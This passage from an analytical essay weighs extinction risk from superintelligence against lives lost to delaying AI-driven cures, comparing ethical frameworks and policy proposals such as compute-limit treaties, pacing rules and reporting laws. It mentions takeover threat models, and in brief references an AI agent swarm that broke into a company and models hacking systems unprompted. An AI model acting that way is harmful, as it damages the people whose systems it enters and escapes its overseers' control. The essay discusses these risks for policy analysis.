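A person who accepts the distinction still has to say how much it counts. One way is to give extra weight to the years of life that a failed launch takes away. Suppose each of those years counts *k* times as much as a year that people lose to ordinary causes. In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch offers 1,360 extra years and puts 40 at risk, so it is better than never launching if the risk is below:

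cutoff = 34 ÷ (34 + *k*)

The last column of the table applies the same weight to the two-year wait, with a 10% launch risk and today's death rate.

| Weight on years that a launch takes away (*k*) | Highest acceptable risk, compared with never launching | Cut in risk that justifies a two-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 77% | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 25% | 0.2 points |

Giving extra weight to harms we cause makes a short delay easier to justify, but it makes little difference if a successful launch would give people the 1,400-year lives Bostrom considers. To reject a 10% risk of catastrophe altogether, someone would have to count a lost year of life about 300 times as heavily if the launch caused the loss, and few people think killing is 300 times as bad as letting die.

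Many people who accept the distinction would say that this misrepresents them. They think Foot's driver must not run the person over, even if there were somewhat more people to rescue. But a rule against imposing any risk of death would forbid ordinary driving, so they need some other way to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, as doctors usually do by asking for the patient's consent.

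### Who has agreed to the risk

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the passenger of course refuses.

Häggström compares the driver with OpenAI's Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which had not yet come out when Häggström wrote. He thinks Altman has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver because nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, the stakes are vastly larger, and the taxi driver at least asks.

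The comparison depends on the benefit being tiny beside the possible loss. That is true of saving five minutes, and probably of one new chatbot, but accelerationists deny that it is true of superintelligence. Suppose one of the relatives is having a heart attack, the hospital is across the bridge, and waiting raises the chance of death by ten percentage points. Jumping now means an expected loss of 0.04 lives (a 1% chance of killing all four people), while waiting means an expected loss of 0.10. Jumping loses fewer lives in expectation, but the driver should still ask the healthy passengers before risking their lives.

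Consent is much harder to get from eight billion people than from one patient. Häggström doubts that the medical rule of informed consent can apply to large engineering projects. If every person had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, but without one, some people would face a risk they had not agreed to. He therefore asks for democratic consent by the whole population, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he goes further and makes the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a minimum condition for building superintelligence.

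This protection is weaker than it may seem. In Pettigrew's example, he thinks the leader of eight climbers should turn back even though five of them, more than 60%, want to go on. If the three reluctant climbers can block the climb, a majority vote does not give an AI company permission to endanger everyone who voted no. Children could not vote at all, though they have the most years to lose. Häggström cites polls which suggest that most people want to slow the race to superintelligence, but he claims this only for the West, and his condition covers the whole world.

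Accelerationists respond by asking who consents to the deaths that a delay allows. Nobody proposes to seek the consent of the 124 million people who would die during a two-year wait. An 85-year-old with heart failure might gladly accept a 10% risk for a chance of recovery, and a majority that voted for a pause would overrule that person.

An AI-risk advocate can reply that people need permission to endanger others but not to withhold help. This reply will not persuade anyone who rejects the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A second reply does not depend on that distinction. A dying patient may take an experimental drug because it endangers only that patient. No company could launch a superintelligence that put only volunteers at risk, so a dying patient's consent to the launch cannot cover the other eight billion people.

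The second reply explains why the patient cannot decide alone, but it does not show that waiting should be the default while humanity decides. Suppose 45% of people favour a launch, 35% oppose it and 20% have no opinion. Under Häggström's condition, the launch would not happen, because it lacks majority support. If a pause needed a majority instead, the launch would go ahead with the same division of opinion, so the choice of default determines the outcome.

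### Putting the worst case first

Some AI-risk advocates defend waiting as the default by appealing to the precautionary principle, which in its usual form recommends acting against a serious threat before the science is certain. Critics complain that people can invoke it against almost anything. To meet this complaint, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to situations that the political philosopher John Rawls had described. As Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, explains, people should give priority to the worst case when:

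- they have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about gains above the minimum that a cautious choice would secure
- the other choices have outcomes that they cannot accept

Under these conditions, people should follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In Gardiner's example, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, you should choose B.

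Gardiner believes that climate change plausibly meets all three conditions. On the second, Gardiner (2004) cites estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world output. The economist Thomas Schelling described the loss for the United States as a two-year delay, with income doubling by 2062 instead of 2060. Gardiner argues that people could regard such a delay as minor compared with a possible catastrophe.

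AI fits the first condition fairly well, at least for those who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the risk of extinction. It does not fit for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of disaster. They do not need the rule, because on their view launching has a lower expected value than not launching.

Whether the second condition holds depends on what a pause would delay. If people only became richer two years later, the case would be almost exactly like Schelling's, and a comfortable person might hardly care. But if the pause delayed gains in lifespan, the cautious choice would not secure a decent minimum for people who would die during the pause, and they would care a great deal about gains above that minimum. The condition therefore fails for the 85-year-old, and for any younger person who badly wants to live for centuries and thinks superintelligence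 is the only way. It fails for more people as the pause gets longer, so the argument supports a short delay far more strongly than a permanent ban.

Extinction clearly meets the third condition, but it is possible whether or not AI development is paused. A paused world could still suffer a nuclear war, or a rival could launch a worse system. If the worst cases are equal, maximin gives no answer. The usual remedy is to exclude far-fetched dangers. Hopster observes that several philosophers require a feared catastrophe to meet a minimum level of plausibility, and Gardiner considers only "realistic" outcomes. But anyone who says that an AI takeover is realistic and that extinction by other means during a two-year pause is not has made a rough judgement of probability, and the first condition assumes that people cannot reliably make such judgements.

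The lawyer Cass Sunstein has criticised Gardiner's approach for years. Sunstein (2003) argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every choice, including doing nothing, because every choice creates some risk. He also objects that Gardiner's second condition makes the rule nearly trivial, since people hardly need a principle to tell them to remove a possible catastrophe when doing so means giving up almost nothing. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), he applies this to AI and writes that eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

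Gardiner answers that a cost can be enormous in dollars and still matter little to people. He imagines a case in which people avoid a climate catastrophe, and guarantee everyone a decent life, by waiting two more years for luxury goods. His argument works for luxuries, but an accelerationist would point out that medicine is not a luxury.

### Sunstein's version for catastrophic harm

Sunstein does not reject precaution altogether. He has built on Gardiner's version to develop a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", which supports strong measures against potentially horrific risks. But he limits the role of maximin. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it will probably make people worse off, and finds it attractive in four situations:

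1. The worst cases are very bad and reasonably likely.
2. They are very unlikely, but so bad that their expected cost is still large.
3. The very worst outcomes may be more likely than moderately bad ones.
4. Nobody can assign any probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two situations, an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits already favours eliminating the worst case. An AI-risk advocate who accepts the median survey answer of 10% is in the first, and one who puts the risk at one in a million may be in the second. Both still have to count the benefits, so their answer depends, as in the earlier calculations, on how much longer people would live and how much future generations count. Maximin has a separate role only in the fourth situation, and Sunstein adds that the case for it there becomes harder if removing the danger would also sacrifice very large gains.

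He also suggests a way to act on partial knowledge. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it even without knowing where in that range they fall. The same test applies to the two-year wait. To be worthwhile for people now alive, the wait has to cut the launch risk by about 1.2 percentage points. If experts agree only that the cut would be between two and eight points, the government should wait. If the range runs from 0.1 to eight points, the test is inconclusive.

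The worst-case rule has a mixed record. Gardiner applied it to genetically modified crops as well as climate change, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein says the crops and nuclear examples now look badly out of date. An accelerationist can reasonably ask why AI should turn out differently, though two fears that did not come true are a small sample.

Other writers would drop or soften the general principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's rule does. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) applies her theory of risk-weighted expected utility to climate policy, giving worse outcomes more weight while still counting better ones.

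Her method suits AI better than maximin does because it lets the prospect of longer life count. Her argument for using it in climate policy applies less well to AI. In climate policy, people now alive would pay for precautions that protect future people, so she asks them to be especially careful with risks that others will bear. With superintelligence, the people who would die waiting for it are largely the same eight billion people whom a failed launch would kill.

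### Who has to prove what

Häggström places the burden of proof on AI developers, who he thinks must show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it. He does not say exactly how small. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept. He puts his own at 2%, partly because he hopes that AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, because if every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

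He argues that developers have so far failed to meet this burden, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter in use, and because researchers have to run a model inside the company before they can test it, which may already be dangerous. These weaknesses are real, but they also mean that no current test could meet his standard, so for now it is in effect a ban on any system that might be dangerous enough to need testing. Two arguments suggest that people who set the burden this way may be giving too little weight to what is lost by waiting.

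#### Deaths from late drugs

Drug regulators face the same choice on a smaller scale. If they approve a bad drug, it kills people, and if they approve a good drug late, people die for lack of it. The harm from a bad drug is far easier to see. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children worldwide. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who had held up its approval. Nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year earlier. In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

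Economists have tried to estimate the harm done by delaying useful drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Both figures come from models. The usual standard of proof in trials gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates that the best figure for a disease as deadly as pancreatic cancer would be roughly 25%, because the patients have so little to lose.

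Accelerationists can conclude from this that officials have a personal reason to delay, since the public blames them for the deaths it can see. The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways, because the agency can withdraw a bad drug and volunteers agree to test it first. The 1992 law also left the burden of proof on the companies and paid for more reviewers, so it is better evidence for faster testing of AI systems than for less testing. The bias towards visible victims also doesn't clearly apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to hold an inquiry. A company deciding whether to launch may therefore find the worst outcome easier to neglect.

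#### The reversal test

The other argument concerns a preference for things as they are. In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, about nine out of ten students given a mug declined to swap it for a chocolate bar, and about nine out of ten given the chocolate declined to swap it for the mug. Taste cannot explain both results. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect this bias in moral arguments. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad needs to explain why the present amount happens to be about right.

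Some people say that living for 150 years would be bad for individuals or for society. Few of them would welcome a fall in life expectancy from 73 years to 40, so they have to explain why a figure near 73 is best. They may have an answer, such as the need for new generations to take over. Without one, they have a poor reason for leaving longer lives out of the case for AI.

Bostrom and Ord add a second version, which they illustrate with intelligence but which can also be applied to length of life. Suppose a poison in the water is about to shorten everyone's life by 20 years, and doctors prevent this with a treatment that adds 20 years. Later the poison disappears, and people can now expect to live 20 years longer than before. If they would refuse to give up the treatment, they had a reason to want it even without the poison.

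The test applies to fewer people in the debate over the speed of AI. AI-risk advocates who want to slow development and accelerationists who want to speed it up both favor a change. Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, only those who preferred the current pace need to explain their preference.

The test is more useful for the two-year wait. Suppose the launch is already due in two years, with a risk of 8%, and a government could bring it forward to today by accepting a risk of 10%. Someone who would refuse both to postpone a launch from today and to bring the later one forward is favouring whichever date is already set. An AI-risk advocate who supports the wait should be willing to say that avoiding the extra two percentage points of risk is worth up to 124 million deaths. An accelerationist who opposes it should be willing to say that saving those people is worth an extra 160 million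 expected deaths, or explain why the years that survivors would gain change the comparison.

Bostrom and Ord's test shifts the burden of proof, but a person can meet that burden. An AI-risk advocate can point out that a government can still launch after a pause but cannot undo a launch, which is a reason to treat pausing and launching differently. As already described, this reason is limited because it depends on what researchers would learn during the pause.

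## How the two are weighed in policy proposals

Nobody has proposed exactly this two-year wait to a government. Campaigners, companies and politicians have proposed measures ranging from a ban that could last decades to a rule that would hold back a new model for two weeks. These measures would delay different things and reduce different risks, so a calculation that supports one may count against another.

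### Bans on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, with no end date, but they do not oppose the technology forever. In "Why don't you care about the values of any entities", an answer on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write, "We do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday."

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint that they ignore the benefits. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy and think the real choice is between a reckless launch that kills everyone and a careful one later. They agree that if an early launch succeeded, it would save people who would die during a delay. But they expect an early launch to fail, in which case superintelligence "kills exactly the same people" whom AI's cures were meant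 to save. For people who are ill now, they recommend ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI and brain preservation.

This reply depends on Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk. Suppose a successful launch would save all 62 million people who would otherwise die in the following year. If the launch has a 95% chance of killing everyone, it saves about 3 million of them in expectation. If the chance is 10%, it saves about 56 million, and the reply that they would die anyway is mostly wrong. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that not believing in the danger is "one thing", while believing in it and gambling anyway is madness.

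Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out such a ban in detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
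- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

People could keep using existing models. But the upper limit is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

The agreement would also stop some research. Each year, better methods have cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²², and developers could train it without telling anyone.

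Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". They expect the halt to last perhaps decades, and think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would lift the restrictions once researchers had solved safety problems for years and had agreed on methods that work, and once controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project were in place. They leave it to world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, but insist that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. In support, they cite nuclear power, where regulators take strict precautions against much less likely and much smaller disasters. An accelerationist can answer that delaying a cure leads to deaths, a more serious harm than the higher electricity prices caused by delaying a power station.

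The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 70,000 people, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

An introductory note begins: "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity." It then lists worries about superintelligence, from economic obsolescence to "even potential human extinction". It credits the benefits to tools and the dangers to superintelligence, without mentioning that superintelligence might also bring cures. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, follows the same pattern and promises a "pro-human AI renaissance" from AI tools. The accelerationists' complaint is fair here. The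 signatories may well believe that the larger benefits of superintelligence can wait, but they should say so.

The statement also has no end date, so nobody can calculate how much would be lost by following it. AI researchers split evenly over how fast AI should advance in the AI Impacts survey, which suggests that a broad consensus is some way off. The requirement for public support could prolong the ban even after scientists agreed that a launch was safe. The ban would then delay cures without making the launch any safer, and its defenders would have to rely on the argument that people should consent to such a change.

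### Slowing down without a ban

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Zvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* supports the letter and reprints it in full. The signatories begin with the benefits, writing that AI "could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed". They warn that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but do not mention extinction.

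Soares objected to that opening, writing that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement that began with better commutes. Zvi agrees that the sentence is too soft but thinks its vagueness let people with very different fears sign the same text. The vagueness evidently also attracted some people who share accelerationist hopes. One signatory at OpenAI promised to stay on the side of "eliminating death and disease" and to fight any permanent pause.

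The letter would not itself delay AI, but a government that has the tools to slow AI is more likely to use them. If having the tools raised the chance of a one-year slowdown by ten percentage points, the expected delay would be about five weeks. Accelerationists can reasonably count those five weeks as a loss. The benefit is that the government could act on what it learns about the danger, which it cannot do without the tools.

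In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown. He believes "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on safety. He adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

He counts the benefits more fully than most people who ask for delay. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His opening list of risks includes loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He worries in particular that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that broke into another company in 2026 could hijack computers across the internet, a recoverable disaster that would perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

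Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for the extra time a slowdown would give as better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing.

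Scher and colleagues reject waiting for more capable models before pausing, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, people have to prevent its misuse as well as its further training. Their disagreement with Amodei is partly about facts, and both sides would learn something if researchers could predict a new model's abilities.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts the last point without explaining it, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that every relevant country joined. If rivals are the main obstacle, a treaty would remove it. If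 the benefits alone make a pause undesirable, Amodei needs to show that the benefits lost to a longer delay would outweigh the reduction in risk.

He also dislikes comparing AI to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since people's choices change the risk. That is a fair criticism of the go/no-go calculations, which hold the risk constant, but it applies less to the two-year wait, which allows the risk to fall.

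#### What the slower pace would amount to

Amodei's legislative proposals include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve its future models. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day version itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project:

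| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that companies follow the rule throughout the acceleration. Another measure, starting a large training run six weeks late while other research continues, delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days in the model. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

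Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, so small estimates suit his argument. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14 days more sharply. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He calculates that even if, optimistically, six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability, the six waiting periods would total only 84 days.

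### Reports and audits

Other measures cause little delay because a company can do the paperwork while it trains its next model. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 sets similar reporting and audit rules. Amodei wants similar duties in federal law, and Lifland supports them.

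Even if a reporting duty held up a launch that would have ended all death at once, it would make up for a one-day delay by cutting the risk of extinction by about one in 47,000. Lost cures therefore give accelerationists little reason to oppose reporting duties, although they may have other reasons, such as the burden on small companies.

It is less clear whether the duties lower the risk at all. Zvi doubts that the law could define a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. A government could also learn from a report that a model is dangerous and still lack the power to stop its launch. Amodei wants the government to have that power, and adding it to a reporting law would start to cause real delays.

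### Benefits first in Washington

US federal policy, by contrast, starts from the benefits. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said. He cited health care as one use of AI and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, but said that not all safety concerns would be dropped.

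The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It also calls for work on biosecurity, because AI could help people make pathogens, and acknowledges that the inner workings of advanced AI are "poorly understood". But it presents this lack of understanding mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other fields where lives are at stake, and it does not discuss extinction.

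Trump went further in September 2026. After Amodei's essay, he refused a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that at the end of the month he promised to "never stifle" a technology bigger than the industrial revolution.

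The same day, he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms, under which the companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems without being instructed to. The signatories set no limit on speed, though they accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

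AI-risk advocates can object that the government counts the gains and leaves out the largest possible loss. Officials may think extinction is very unlikely, but then they should say how unlikely. A promise never to slow AI down applies however large the danger is, just as a permanent ban applies however large the benefits are.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. That is a good reason not to pause alone for ten years, but a weak reason to refuse a 14-day wait. Trump cited the size of the American lead ("we're leading by a lot") as a reason not to slow down, while Amodei thinks the lead allows some precautions.

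### What a one-year delay costs

About 62 million people die each year. A one-year delay would cause that many deaths only if a launch would have ended all death immediately and worldwide.

Even Amodei's forecast is slower than that. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought this might prevent or cure most infectious diseases and cancers and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. These would be enormous gains, but they would take several years to arrive and would not eliminate death.

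Trials account for much of the time it takes to bring a new drug to patients. The trade association BIO found that drugs approved in the United States between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years to go from the first human trial to approval, and that only about 8% of the drugs that entered trials succeeded. Approved drugs can also take years to reach the people who need them. Effective drug combinations for HIV appeared in 1996, but about twenty years passed before half of all people with the virus were taking them.

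If the new treatments take ten years to reach patients, someone who dies next year will die whether the launch happens today or a year from now. A one-year delay would instead harm people who would die in the eleventh year, just before the treatments arrive. This weakens one argument for haste, since an 85-year-old with heart failure would probably die before the cure came.

However, a slow rollout does not reduce the total number of deaths caused by a delay, though it changes who dies and when. If treatments prevented 3 million more deaths each year until they reached everyone and prevented 30 million a year, starting a year late would mean 3 million fewer people saved in each of ten years, or 30 million altogether. A one-year delay would lead to the same number of deaths if the treatments reached everyone immediately.

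What does reduce the total is medical progress during the delay. Medicine does not stand still while governments wait, so a year of delay sets it back by less than a year:

time lost per year of delay = 1 − (speed of progress during the delay ÷ speed after launch)

If superintelligence would make medicine progress ten times as fast as now, in line with Amodei's forecast, delaying it by a year sets medicine back by 0.9 years. If narrow AI makes medicine progress three times as fast during the delay, the setback falls to 0.7 years. The table combines these setbacks with different guesses about how many deaths the treatments would eventually prevent. The last column gives the cut in extinction risk that would save the same number of people, counting each life equally.

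| Deaths that the treatments eventually prevent | Speed of progress during the delay | Speed after launch | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Equivalent cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, at once | none | immediate | 62 million | 0.8 points |
| Half | as now | 10 times | 28 million | 0.35 points |
| Half | 3 times | 10 times | 22 million | 0.3 points |
| Half | 3 times | 4 times | 8 million | 0.1 points |
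| A tenth | 3 times | 4 times | 1.6 million | 0.02 points |

Nobody has measured any of these speeds, and the results differ by a factor of 40. The loss from a delay depends heavily on whether trials would hold back a superintelligence. If they limited progress to four times the present speed, a delay would sacrifice far less than if progress could be ten times as fast. So if Javorsky is right that experiments and money are what medicine lacks, the promised cures are less impressive and less would be lost by postponing them.

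Amodei replied to this in his 2024 essay, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly. In a trial with 2,000 elderly people in each group, where 2% would normally die each year, about 80 people in the untreated group would die within two years. If the drug halved the death rate, about 40 would die in the treated group, and the difference would be obvious. If it cut the death rate by a twentieth, about 76 would die, and chance could easily explain the gap, so researchers would need a much larger or longer trial. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs would therefore also make trials faster. The first Covid-19 vaccines, which worked very well, went from design to approval in less than a year.

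Some waiting would remain even with better drugs, though. A two-year trial can show that a treatment lowers the death rate of 75-year-olds, but not whether it is safe to take for fifty years. People who would otherwise die soon may accept that uncertainty, but healthy young people may not.

### The proposals compared

The next table applies two of these estimates, 62 million and 22 million deaths a year, to the proposals. It counts Lifland's delays as delays to the cures too, which is a simplification, and uses 20 years as an example of a halt that lasts decades.

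| Proposal | Delay | Lives lost | Equivalent cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to a training run | 2 to 3 days | 0.15 to 0.4 million | 0.002 to 0.005 points |
| 14-day waiting period | about 4 weeks | 1.7 to 4.8 million | 0.02 to 0.06 points |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 4 months | 7 to 21 million | 0.1 to 0.3 points |
| Amodei's longer option | 2 years | 43 to 124 million | 0.5 to 1.6 points |
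| A long halt | 20 years | 430 million to 1.2 billion | 5 to 16 points |

For people who think the risk is about 10%, short delays need to achieve very little to be worthwhile. Even on the higher estimate of deaths, a 14-day wait is worthwhile if it removes about one two-hundredth of that risk. But researchers may not be able to find and fix anything important in 14 days, in which case millions of people may die for nothing.

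On the higher estimate, the long halt would lead to more expected deaths than a 10% risk of extinction, even if it removed the whole risk. On the lower estimate, it is worthwhile only if it removes more than half of that risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate their proposed agreement, but someone who counts only people now alive, and counts each life equally, need not accept this. Their argument is much stronger if future generations count, or if the risk is as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. At a 95% risk, a halt that removed a sixth of the risk would be worthwhile on either estimate.

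Some halts would also end early. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, an agreement between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. Such a halt would delay the cures by much less than 20 years but leave less time to make the launch safe.

### Exempting medical AI

The lower estimate of deaths assumes that narrow AI makes medicine advance three times as fast during the delay, so it depends heavily on whether a ban would allow such AI. Supporters of a ban say that it would. Article IV of the draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the governing council exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities by a two-thirds majority. An exempt project could exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision.

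Such projects would need the exemption. EvolutionaryScale reported using slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins and cannot do general intellectual work. Under the draft treaty, the council would have to vote to allow its successor. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council starts with only two members, the United States and China. If the two-thirds rule applied there, either country could block the other's medical models.

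The ban on research is harder to confine. Scher and colleagues want it to be as narrow as possible, and they believe it would affect only thousands or tens of thousands of specialists. But better training methods discovered for chatbots often help protein models too. If the treaty stopped the search for such methods, medical AI would probably improve more slowly, even with an exemption.

An exemption may also leave some of the danger in place. A model that is good at designing treatments may also be good at designing toxins or viruses, which is why the Action Plan has a section on biosecurity. This risk is smaller than that of losing control to a superintelligence, but an exempt medical project would still need close supervision.

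Barnett and other accelerationists reply that narrow tools cannot deliver the largest benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* links much longer healthy lives to AI that can replace human researchers, which it predicts will compress decades of science into years or months. Amodei's forecast also assumes AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including planning and directing experiments, and not just analysing data. An AI-risk advocate therefore cannot promise the cures Amodei forecasts and also rule out the systems he expects to find them.

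Yudkowsky answers that gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI give sick people better odds than a superintelligence would. This is true if the superintelligence would almost certainly kill them. If the risk were 10%, the comparison would also depend on how quickly each route would bring cures, and neither side has good evidence about that.

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing general-purpose models during a halt, so medicine would keep some of AI's benefits. The later a halt began, the more capable these models would be and the less medicine would lose. But Scher and colleagues also warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, a government would have to restrict its use as well as its training. An early halt would protect people from such models without those restrictions, but it would leave medicine with weaker tools for as long as it lasted.
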